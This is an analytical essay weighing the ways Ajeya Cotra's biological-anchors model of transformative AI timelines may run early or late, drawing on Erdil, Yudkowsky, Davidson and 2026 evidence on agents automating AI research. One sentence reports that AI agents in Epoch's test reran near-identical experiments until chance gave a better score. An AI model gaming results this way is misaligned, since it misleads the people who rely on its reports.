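Governments could delay transformative AI by agreeing to halt its development, but the usual objection is that countries won't give up the advantage of being first. One commenter pointed out that people once said this about nuclear weapons too. Bertrand Russell thought only a world government could stop nations from building and using them, which turned out to be too pessimistic. But AI earns its owners money and nuclear weapons don't, so the comparison probably understates how hard it would be to agree on a halt. Some AI safety researchers still want governments to build the ability to halt frontier AI development, in case the political will appears.

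A rough calculation shows how much this risk matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a halt that delays everything by 20 years. The chance of TAI by 2050 becomes

$$0.8 \times 46\% + 0.2 \times 8\% \approx 38\%$$

because in the worlds with a halt, 2050 looks like 2030 in the original forecast. The median moves from 2052 to somewhere between 2057 and 2061, depending on how fast the curve rises in the 2050s. A regulation that delays AI by only two or three years would be hard to distinguish from the other errors in the model.

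An economic depression or a war could also interrupt progress. At 0.5% a year, the chance of a depression is about 10% over two decades. A war over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made, could cut off the chip supply, but it could also lead governments to spend far more on AI. Analysts who count only the ways such events slow progress will predict too late a date for transformative AI.

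Investors might also lose interest. Erdil points out that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, and that growth then slowed by a factor of ten. A similar slowdown in AI would affect spending, and it might also stop computation from getting cheaper, because chip makers pay for research out of their sales.

Effective compute in 2026 is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 5.3 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap if spending stayed flat.

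| What keeps improving after 2026 | Growth in effective compute, times a year | Years to the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the observed rates | 10.7 | 5 |
| Algorithms and FLOP per dollar | 4.1 to 4.8 | 8 to 9 |
| Algorithms only | 3.0 | 11 |

A spending plateau therefore delays transformative AI by about three years, or six if hardware stops improving as well. The same figures apply to a legal limit on the size of training runs, as long as algorithms continue to improve. These estimates are probably too low, since researchers need a lot of computation for experiments, and algorithmic progress would slow without it.

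### Moore's law

Nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's law is based on the point that if hardware improves for long enough, someone can afford even an absurd method such as simulating all of evolution.

The assumption about hardware progress matters a good deal for the probability of TAI by 2100. Cotra's model gives 34% with no further improvement in hardware, 52% with an improvement of about 860-fold, and 78% with her full projection. Each factor of ten adds six to eight points, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude. Another critic misread the rise from 34% to 52% as the effect of a sixfold improvement, which would make the model look broken.

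The rising cost of chip factories is a reason to expect hardware progress to slow. According to a calculation in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, while world output doubles only about every 25. A plant that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output by about 2047, which would already make investment difficult, and all of world output by about 2080. Newer factories produce more computation, however, so a rising price per factory doesn't by itself stop the price per FLOP from falling.

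Alexander replies that Moore's law is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits Earth. The comparison is weak, because a serious slowdown in chip progress over 80 years is far more likely than a meteor strike. His better reply is that progress has been so fast that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the long-run limit hardly affects the date. Nostalgebraist's objection becomes important again if other obstacles delay AI into the 2040s or later.

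### The case for a wait of several decades

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument by one of its researchers, Ege Erdil, for much longer timelines than most people in the field expected. His median estimate for full automation of remote work, meaning all jobs that people can do from home, was about 20 years. He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

Erdil starts from revenue, because he thinks it tracks AI's economic effect better than impressions of how clever the models are. Workers in the United States earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done remotely, and from this he estimates a world total of about $20 trillion. If the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that pace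 it would take about 250 years, which Erdil considers too pessimistic.

His preferred forecast lies between these extremes, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He says the exact figure isn't essential, because any allowance for a slowdown leads to a wait of several decades. That isn't right. Reaching $20 trillion takes about seven doublings. If the first takes a year and the growth rate then falls by a fraction r at each doubling, the wait is

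$$T = \sum_{k=0}^{6} \frac{1}{(1-r)^k}$$

This gives 26 years if r is 30%, but only 15 years if it is 20% and 10 years if it is 10%. Erdil's conclusion depends on a fairly sharp slowdown. A commenter also objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, which may differ a lot from the work they get from it.

Another premise is that AI's speed advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at the research tasks done by AI agents. Erdil relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills evolution refined over a long time are hard to automate even when people find them easy. He expects that when AI workers first take over all remote work, they will need at least as much computation as the brains they replace.

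Cotra's model leaves out a limit on deployment, which is the total computation available to run AI. Erdil estimates that all Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024. All human brains together perform about 10²⁵, or 2,500 times as much. He thinks AI could pass that level within 20 years if companies spent $10 trillion a year on data centres. If the total stock of computation doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 11 years.

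The limit on how many copies of a model can run at once matters most if TAI takes relatively little computation to train. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, as Cotra assumes, and training takes 100 days. After a training run of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the same computers could run about 350 million copies at human speed. After a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, they could run only about 116,000. If training becomes affordable early, the system may therefore be capable enough to transform the economy but run in too few copies to do so for several years.

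Erdil also thinks there is only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI will speed up its own algorithmic progress tenfold without much more hardware. If such a feedback loop happens, his revenue trend would be of little use for predicting what follows. His argument is much better for estimating when AI will have replaced most remote workers than when it will be able to do AI research.

### From a capable system to faster growth

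Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would accelerate economic growth tenfold, to between 20% and 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Cotra says most economists think even 6% growth is implausible this century.

Because of the condition about profitable use, slow adoption doesn't delay TAI under her definition. If hospitals take ten years to buy a system that would pay for itself immediately, the system still counts as transformative from the start. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown with full adoption, so anyone who scores the forecast by measured growth will include the adoption lag in TAI's arrival date.

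Other obstacles do count under the definition. In the United States, remote jobs account for about 46% of wages, and wages are about 60% of output, so remote work makes up roughly 28% of output. In a standard economic model with that share held constant, ten times as much remote labour would only about double output. To keep the economy growing by 25% a year through remote work alone, AI would have to multiply that labour by 2.2 every year. Faster research and capable robots would make that growth easier to sustain, but building robots requires factories and materials.

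One commenter defended Cotra's report using the strict definition, saying that a median around 2050 is still reasonable and that their own is 2045. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible, but he is discussing artificial general intelligence, and he says most current forecasts for it fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The two views are compatible. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work by 2033 and the economy takes another 12 years to reach 20% growth, a forecast of 2050 would be 17 years too late for the ability and five years too late for the growth.

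As of late 2026, world economic growth hasn't accelerated by close to tenfold, so transformative AI hasn't arrived by that measure. This is almost no evidence against Cotra's forecast, which gave only an 8% chance of arrival by 2030. It also can't show that her date was too late, however capable the models have become.

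## What could bring transformative AI sooner than the model says?

Transformative AI will arrive before Cotra's affordability date if developers find a cheaper way to build it than the training run she priced. She expected such ways to exist. In a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she describes her single large model as one path among many, and reasons that whoever can afford that path can also afford any cheaper one. If the large model would work and her inputs are right, her probabilities "should be underestimates". Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that the probabilities were too low, but she thought delays her forecast left out made this unclear.

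### Several systems instead of one

*Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander's first review of the report, mentions that Cotra thought a collection of systems might be a more likely route to transformative AI than a single model. The Industrial Revolution, for example, came from many technologies working together.

Her own formula, in which training compute rises with the 1.8th power of a model's size, gives an idea of the saving. Compared with one large model, ten models of a tenth the size would take

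$$10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{1.8} = 10^{-0.8} \approx 0.16$$

or about a sixth of the computation. That is worth two years at the growth rate Cotra assumed after 2025. If ten companies each train one of the models, the largest single run needs only 1/63 as much computation, which is worth 4.6 years. But this assumes that the work divides neatly, so that a model with a tenth of the size can do a tenth of the job. Much valuable work draws on many kinds of knowledge at once, and developers since 2020 have mostly preferred to train one general model and use it for everything.

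A single system could also take less compute to train than Cotra's if it is far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI, such as having plenty of examples or having answers that are easier for people to check than to produce. A system that excels at such tasks could do a lot of economically valuable work without matching a brain at every task.

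Davidson also cautions that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. An AI system with uneven abilities would transform the economy early only if the tasks it can't do don't hold up everything else.

### Yudkowsky's argument from new methods

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, which is that Cotra's forecast errs in a known direction because a better method will replace the one she priced. His argument goes roughly like this:

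1. Cotra's requirement belongs to one method, which is to train a very large neural network by gradient descent (many small corrections to its parameters).
2. Computation is expensive, so researchers keep looking for methods that need less of it.
3. Given decades, they will probably find one. AI has already moved from hand-written logical rules to tree search, then to statistics on large datasets, then to deep learning.
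4. Developers will switch to a new method if it is cheaper and keep the old one if it isn't.
5. The cost of the present method is therefore an upper limit, and a date calculated from it is more likely to be too late than too early.

The conclusion also requires the present method to work with the amount of computation Cotra estimates, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". If he was right, there is no upper limit, and transformative AI has to wait until someone thinks of a new method. Alexander raises this problem in his Astral Codex Ten review and adds that the method that works might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needs more than Hans Moravec assumed in his 1988 forecast.

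Yudkowsky expected new methods to make training less like evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and more like childhood, in which a child gets as much as possible out of each experience. He offered this with some embarrassment because it is itself a rough argument from biology. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is about ten orders of magnitude above the raw computation of a childhood, so a method that removed two of those orders of magnitude would bring her date forward by about five years. The comparison makes savings plausible but gives little indication of when they will come.

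He also doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent changes of method at all. At Cotra's rate, algorithms became roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If that were right, the techniques of 2006 could reproduce any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computation, which hardly anybody believes.

Christiano's comparison of chess programs helps to explain why. Modern software could match the winner of the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation. That means the computation needed halved every 3.5 years over 20 years of progress, but modern hardware would have helped far more. To reach the standard of 2015, however, better software matters more than better hardware, because the old programs barely improve however much computation they get. A commenter, Mark Xu, drew the general conclusion that each algorithm has a range over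 which extra computation helps, and that newer algorithms mostly extend the range.

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that computation and new methods arrive together, since people usually find a method once they have enough computation to experiment with it. If so, the growth trends already include most changes of method, and a separate correction would count them twice. Charlie Steiner objected that better software could change the computation required for transformative AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that its effect is much less predictable than progress in hardware.

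In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's calculation gives a soft upper limit, because something close to existing methods would probably work with enough computation and a few more decades of ideas. He disagreed about how soon a replacement for those methods would come. He argued that deep learning had been behind most breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and that the field's more frequent changes of direction before 2012 probably reflected how little progress it was making. So he saw no reason to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040.

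Karnofsky has been more accurate about method so far than Yudkowsky. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, though with much more reinforcement learning than before, and they did not stall near the level of GPT-4. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, summarises METR's task time horizons, which rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Yudkowsky restricted his prediction to the exact GPT design and the training techniques of the time, so the greater use of reinforcement learning arguably gives him a partial excuse.

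Yudkowsky looks right about the direction of the bias, however, since AI's abilities have grown faster than Cotra's trends implied. Most of the improvements accumulated within one paradigm, and she set her model's parameter for such improvements too low.

### Ceilings that progress has nearly reached

Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress, three orders of magnitude for the medium-horizon anchor, also looks too low now. By 2026 algorithms had improved by 2.9 orders of magnitude if they improved threefold a year, and by 4.7 at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Her ceiling can hold only if progress is about to stop, or if many of the gains on today's tasks don't carry over to a transformative task.

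Cotra's cap on spending, 1% of GDP, is harder to judge. Davidson's compute-centric framework suggests a strong incentive to exceed it, since AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work might add about $10 trillion a year to output. If the cap were 5% of GDP, the largest training run could use five times as much computation. That wouldn't change a forecast of transformative AI in the 2030s, when spending would still be below either cap. It would bring a forecast in the 2050s forward by about five years, because Cotra's other trends have slowed by then.

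### Automating AI research first

In 2022, Cotra lowered the bar from automating science as a whole to automating most of AI research. This reduces the computation required and also changes how long the remaining work takes.

In her example, human researchers would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly get AI developers that make the field ten times faster, they need one year instead. Transformative AI then arrives nine years earlier, even though an AI scientist is just as hard to build as before.

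A commenter replied that this treats researchers' labour as the main limit on progress, when AI research also needs computation to run experiments. Cotra had cited surprisingly fast progress on several benchmarks. The commenter pointed out that most of the surprise came from two of them, a set of competition mathematics problems and an exam covering many subjects. Researchers had made progress on both by combining fairly simple, known techniques with a huge amount of computation.

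A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share w of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If w is a half and s is ten, S is only 1.8, and Cotra's ten years become five and a half. Even infinitely fast AI developers would need five years. If w is a tenth and s is still ten, ten years become less than two. Faster thinkers can also reduce w by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, so the formula underestimates the speedup if it holds w fixed. But a tenfold acceleration is hard to achieve unless researchers can avoid most of their experiments.

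### The feedback loop in Davidson's model

Cotra's example has one sudden jump, whereas automation is more likely to come in stages. Davidson's model estimates what happens during those stages. It replaces Cotra's steady trends with equations from economics in which hardware and algorithms improve faster when more money and labour go into research.

The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. When AI can do about 6% of them, investors realise how valuable it is and spend much more on chips, training runs and research. AI also takes over some research tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining ones. Both changes make hardware and algorithms improve faster, so effective compute rises faster, the next system can do a larger share of tasks, and the cycle repeats.

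Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do 100% of cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can readily do 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably automate the task with less than a year of work on its systems. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, so if the 100% level requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the 20% level would require 10³² FLOP.

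At that mark, Davidson expects AI to have automated 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would make the research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. Most of the speedup comes from moving people to other tasks. If AI does 20% of the tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other 80%, which alone makes them 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as productive. The effect grows as AI takes over more tasks. In Davidson's simulations, automation makes the time from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times shorter, and he expects it to take around three years.

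Davidson's changes to Cotra's framework move the median from 2053 to 2043. With its best-guess settings, which Crox later revised, the model gives 2040. The loop accounts for only part of the ten-year shift. Davidson also expects developers to have enough chips by the mid-2030s to run hundreds of millions of copies of their best systems, and they could use these copies to get better answers from a mediocre model. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts will produce one 88% of the time. He thinks running so many copies could easily bring the date forward by about five years if the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP.

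Davidson's feedback loop saves fewer years if the trends are already fast. Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes about ten years at Cotra's post-2025 growth rate, so a 2.5-fold speedup saves six. At the observed rate of 10.7 times a year, closing the gap takes about four years, and the same speedup saves a little over two. Even that may overstate the saving, because the observed rate already includes the rapid growth in investment since 2020, which is part of what the loop is meant to produce. A forecaster who corrects Cotra's trends and then subtracts ten years for feedback is counting some of the same progress twice.

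### A criticism of Davidson's model

One critic read the model's code and found that the gap between two of Davidson's estimates, the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100%, also determines how hard it is to automate the first few per cent. Suppose someone thinks full automation takes 10³⁹ FLOP instead of Davidson's 10³⁶, but still thinks 20% takes 10³². The code then lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by a factor of twelve. As a result, investors in the model notice AI's value about two and a half years sooner, only because of how the curve is drawn.

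The critic also disputes Davidson's general conclusion that, if the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, a slower transition from 20% to 100% brings full automation sooner. Davidson's reason is that useful AI starts helping with research earlier. The critic replies that if the transition is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the same problem could also limit how much AI helps research, and shows that Davidson's own model then gives a later date under some settings.

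More fundamentally, the critic considers it premature to discuss which way such a model is biased before anyone has shown that its equations resemble the real world. This is a good objection to the size of the effect, and the ten-year shift deserves little confidence. The objection is less convincing for the direction, because Cotra's trends are unaffected by AI's own progress. It is difficult to see how useful AI could make people less willing to invest in AI or slow their research, unless its success also frightens governments into stopping it.

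### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, but they are much better at some parts than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

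People still came up with most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, some researchers described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

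Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with such an idea by themselves by asking two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

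Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, so people would have to check everything they reported. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but Owen and Bye found that even these models didn't fully match it. This suggests that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them.

Other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents competently read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, but they were bad at deciding which hypothesis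 was worth a week of computation and at recognising a dead end. Neither spent even half its budget. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models an open-ended optimisation task and found that none produced a fundamentally new method.

These tests are a fair measure of whether AI can replace researchers, but an agent that can't complete a project alone may still make the project faster. A survey of OpenAI's researchers offers a way to estimate by how much. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Suppose research output depends on computation and labour with weights a and 1 − a, and agents multiply it by u. If both sacrifices would hurt as much as losing the agents,

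$$\frac{1}{u} = 0.7^{a} = 0.6^{1-a}$$

which gives a ≈ 0.59 and u ≈ 1.23. On this estimate agents make research a little over 20% more productive, close to what Davidson expected when AI could do a fifth of research tasks. It also suggests that computation limits research at least as much as labour does. People may not answer hypothetical questions very accurately, of course, and those who use agents all day may overvalue them.

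The futurist Ramez Naam reaches a compatible estimate by another route. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that means each gain in AI leads to a further gain 10% to 20% as large, the further gains add up to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

or 1.11 to 1.25 times the original progress. Above r = 1 the sum has no limit, and that is the runaway case that Naam considers unlikely soon.

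The table shows how much different accelerations in algorithmic progress, from its average rate of threefold a year, would shorten the wait for the medium-horizon anchor, assuming physical computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. The anchor was 5.3 orders of magnitude away in 2026.

| Speed of algorithmic research | Basis | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Trend since 2020 | 5.1 |
| 1.2 times | OpenAI's survey | 4.7 |
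| 1.8 times | Davidson, with 40% of research tasks automated | 3.7 |
| 10 times | Cotra's example | 1.0 |

At its estimated strength in 2026, the loop therefore brings the date forward by only about five months. It is unlikely to stay that weak for five years, since agents' success rate on the shorter research tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI's researchers disagree about how long people will keep supplying the ideas, and one told the company they had no confidence that people's advantage would last. But a few good ideas can matter more than many routine tasks. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* gives an example from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where one human invention, the Muon optimiser, cut the training time by 21%.

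## Does the direction of the bias depend on the year being forecast?

According to Karnofsky, Cotra wrote that her forecast was probably too aggressive for the next few years, too conservative for dates more than 50 years away, and most useful in between. Researchers have little time within a few years, but plenty over several decades, to find a cheaper route to transformative AI or to deal with any obstacle that remains once the computation is affordable. Cotra guessed that these two effects roughly cancel in the middle of the distribution, so she rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050 and used that as her median for the arrival of transformative AI.

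This reasoning may have slightly affected her figure for 2036. The model gives 18% by that year, and in 2022 she recalled her 2020 estimate as about 15%. But the three-point difference could easily be due to rounding.

### What the correction does to the curve

Let F be the model's probability that the training run is affordable by a given year. Let d be the chance that an obstacle is still holding up transformative AI in that year even though the run is affordable, and s the chance that a cheaper route has already worked even though the run is not affordable. The corrected probability is

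$$P = F(1-d) + (1-F)\,s$$

Cotra argues that d falls over time while s rises. The table shows the effect. The values of F come from her model, but those of d and s are invented for illustration.

| Year | Model (F) | Still held up (d) | Cheaper route has worked (s) | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 60% | 1% | 4% |
| 2036 | 18% | 45% | 4% | 13% |
| 2052 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
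| 2064 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 68% |
| 2100 | 78% | 3% | 55% | 88% |

The corrected curve starts below the original, crosses it at the median and ends above it, so it is steeper in the middle. The model's original curve rises from 10% to 60% in about 32 years, while the corrected curve, which uses these invented figures, does so in about 25, from 2034 to 2059.

The correction leaves the median unchanged but halves the probability for 2030. It is still small compared with the general uncertainty. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes Cotra as saying that anything from about 2% to about 45% could be defensible for 2036. The corrected 13% for that year is also above the 10% that Open Philanthropy had been using as its working assumption.

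### The near years

The model's probability is too high in a given year only if

$$\frac{s}{d} < \frac{F}{1-F}$$

For 2030 the right-hand side is 0.087, so the model's 8% is too high only if a shortcut is less than about an eleventh as likely as a delay. If d is 60%, the correction disappears when s reaches 5%, and above that the 8% is too low. The model gives early years little probability, so a delay can remove only a little and a shortcut can add much more. The claim that the model's probabilities for near years are too high therefore requires shortcuts to be very unlikely.

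Whether they are that unlikely depends partly on what counts as finding one. Inventing a training method takes years, but a forecaster can also decide that a less capable system would be enough, which takes no development time. Cotra did this in 2022, when she concluded that automating most of AI research would be enough.

Cotra's model also already includes some of the correction. Cotra marked down the probability of the lowest compute requirements, moving about 3.5 percentage points to higher ones, and most of those points would otherwise have counted towards arrival before 2030. If those low-compute training runs would have failed for lack of data or suitable environments, cutting the 2030 figure again for the same obstacles partly double-counts them.

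A more serious problem is that the argument takes F as given. If the trends are wrong, F is wrong too, and the error can be much larger than the correction. At the growth rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, 10.7 times a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute reaches 2 × 10³³ FLOP in 2030. Under Cotra's settings, it doesn't reach that level until around 2040, when her curve is at about 26%. Combining her distribution for the requirement with the observed growth therefore gives about 26% for 2030 instead of 8%. Applying the harsh 2030 values of d and s from the table lowers this to 11%, which is still above the 8% that was supposed to be too high.

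A feedback loop, in which early AI systems help pay for or speed up the next ones, works in the same direction. It can do so just by making the expected route to transformative AI affordable sooner, even if it produces no new route.

Uncertainty about the size of the correction also raises the early probabilities. Suppose that factors outside the model are equally likely to make transformative AI arrive ten years before the affordability date or ten years after it. The chance of arrival by 2030 is then the average of the model's values for 2040 and 2020, or about 13%. Cotra told Filan that such factors are a reason to smooth out the model's output, which flattens the curve, but her argument about near and distant years makes it steeper. Which effect is larger in the early years depends on how confident a forecaster is that delays will outweigh shortcuts in that period.

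The claim is safest for the years immediately after she wrote, but events so far barely test it because the model gave less than a 5% probability to arrival by 2026. The argument can't be applied unchanged to 2030, because developers have had six years since 2020 to work on the obstacles she had in mind and have removed some of them, such as the shortage of good training environments for coding.

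### The distant years

For 2100, by contrast, the model's probability is too low only if s is more than 3.5 times d, because there is far more probability to lose than to gain. That is easy to believe for technical obstacles, because it would be surprising if a problem with data or reliability lasted for decades after the computation became affordable.

Unlike obstacles that fade with time, a lasting ban or a collapse of the industry could happen in any decade, so the chance that at least one has happened keeps growing. If there were a 20% chance that such an obstacle was still blocking an affordable training run in 2100, s would have to exceed 71% for the model's estimate for that year to be too low. Cotra's case for the distant years therefore works much better as a forecast of what happens if AI research continues normally.

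Her projection of hardware prices, one of the inputs, gave her another reason to think the probabilities for distant years were too low. The projection levels off, but in a passage that Hadshar quotes, she said she would bet on progress eventually going past that plateau, possibly by several orders of magnitude. She mentioned optical computing among other technologies. She considered the price forecast most solid until about 2040 and "likely incorrect" after that. Another tenfold improvement in hardware would add roughly six percentage points to the probability for 2100 but would hardly change the probability for 2036.

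But she doesn't seem to have expected a large upward correction overall. Her best guess for 2100 was 80%, close to the model's 78%, and she thought she might end up defending anything from 60% to 90%, a range that extends further below 80% than above it.

### The cancellation at the median

At the median F is 50%, so the two effects cancel exactly when d equals s. The model does not require them to be equal. Cotra judged that they were about the same size, but someone who takes obstacles more seriously can reasonably disagree. With a d of 30% and an s of 10%, the corrected probability for 2052 is 40%, and given the slope of the corrected curve after that year, the median would move about seven years later. Rohin Shah disagreed in this way when he moved the median to 2055 or 2060 to account for reliability and alignment.

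Even if Cotra was right about the sizes of d and s, they cancel at only one date, assuming d is falling and s is rising. Her rounded median therefore doesn't justify leaving the model's probabilities for 2036 or 2100 unadjusted. Errors in the trends can also still shift the median, because they change F itself.

### What happened when Cotra revised her forecast

In August 2022 Cotra gave new probabilities of 10% by about 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The rise from 10% to 60% now took about 24 years, compared with about 32 years (2032 to 2064) in her earlier forecast.

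The argument about near and distant years correctly predicts a narrower climb. But it also predicts that the early probabilities should fall, and they rose. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 doubled from the model's 8%, and the probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The probability by 2050 also rose, by half.

Shortening every interval in the 2020 model by a third is a simpler change and fits the new figures better. This would happen if effective compute grew 50% faster, measured in orders of magnitude per year. The table compares the resulting dates with Cotra's. The 2020 dates for 15% and 35% are interpolated.

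| Probability | 2020 model | Two-thirds of the wait from 2020 | Cotra's 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2028 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2034 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 35% | 2044 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2052 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2049 | 2050 |

No date differs by more than two years, and the largest gap is at the estimate readers found hardest to accept, 10% by 2026. Several pointed out that it left only five percentage points for the next four years, then 20 for the six years after that. One suggested 5% by 2026 instead, which would move the 10% mark to about 2028, the same as in the faster model.

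Shortening every wait by a third also narrows the climb, to about 21 years, so the narrowing is consistent with both a faster trend and Cotra's original argument. The early probabilities help distinguish the two, and they look like the result of a faster trend.

This is an imperfect test, because Cotra didn't produce her new numbers by speeding up the old model. Her most important reason for the revision was a lower bar for transformative AI, so some of the increase in her probability for 2030 comes from forecasting an easier event. Still, the revision shows how weak the original premise was, because within two years she found changes that outweighed whatever she had allowed for near-term delays.

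The later part of the new curve is also flatter than her original argument would suggest. Between 2036 and 2040 the probability rises by 3.75 points a year, but in the 2040s it rises by only one point a year. A reader objected that someone who reached 2040 without transformative AI would have only a 20% chance of seeing it in the following decade. Cotra replied that the forecast assumed a spending boom. While spending grows quickly, each year adds a lot of computation and therefore a good chance of success, but by the 2040s or 2050s companies would struggle to keep increasing their budgets. The reader accepted this but thought that, because nobody could know the boom would end around 2040, the yearly increase in probability should fall more gradually.

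Cotra also said that if most of her reasons for expecting transformative AI fairly soon turned out to be wrong, her probability would climb very slowly towards 75%. In 2020 she had thought that human ingenuity would have time to do better than the model predicted in the distant future. By 2022 she saw a long wait partly as a sign that her reasons for optimism about the technology had been mistaken. Both views can be true, because if transformative AI had not arrived by 2050, researchers would have more time to work on it, but the delay would also suggest that the problem is harder than it looked.

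Her near-term probabilities have since risen again. She gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032 for a milestone substantially easier than transformative AI. The 2020 model gives transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. Even if transformative AI follows the milestone by two years, her probabilities are still three to four times as high as the model's.

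## How do analysts combine the biases into one forecast?

Cotra judged that the delays and easier routes missing from her model roughly cancel out at the median. Other forecasters have changed the model's inputs, added mechanisms to it, spread its probabilities more widely, or used it only to rule out extreme views. These methods can produce dates many years apart from the same list of biases.

### Netting by judgment

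The simplest method is to guess how many years each omitted factor would add to or subtract from the forecast, then adjust the forecast by the total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, does this with a model descended from Cotra's. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when there will be an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its software engineers.

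The net correction can change direction between two milestones in the same model. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, got late 2030 from the model and moved it later, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. For a later milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, his median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out automation in chip-making and in the wider economy.

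Netting the biases requires a forecaster to know the size and direction of errors that nobody has modelled. Lifland had already moved an earlier model's date from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and the group later found mistakes that had made that model's date too early. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes him in November 2026 moving his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. That milestone comes after automated coding, so if the new forecast is roughly right, his second allowance went in the wrong direction.

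Some people count the arguments on each side and ignore their sizes, which can shift a forecast in the wrong direction. For example, in a forecast with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6 times a year, Chinchilla's greater need for data adds 1.8 years, and Hobbhahn's slower fall in the price of computation adds about half a year. Faster algorithmic progress removes eight and a half years. Two of the three corrections favour a later date, but together they should move the forecast about six years earlier. The count also depends on how people divide the arguments, since data, training environments and human feedback can be counted as one obstacle or three.

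### Errors that share a direction

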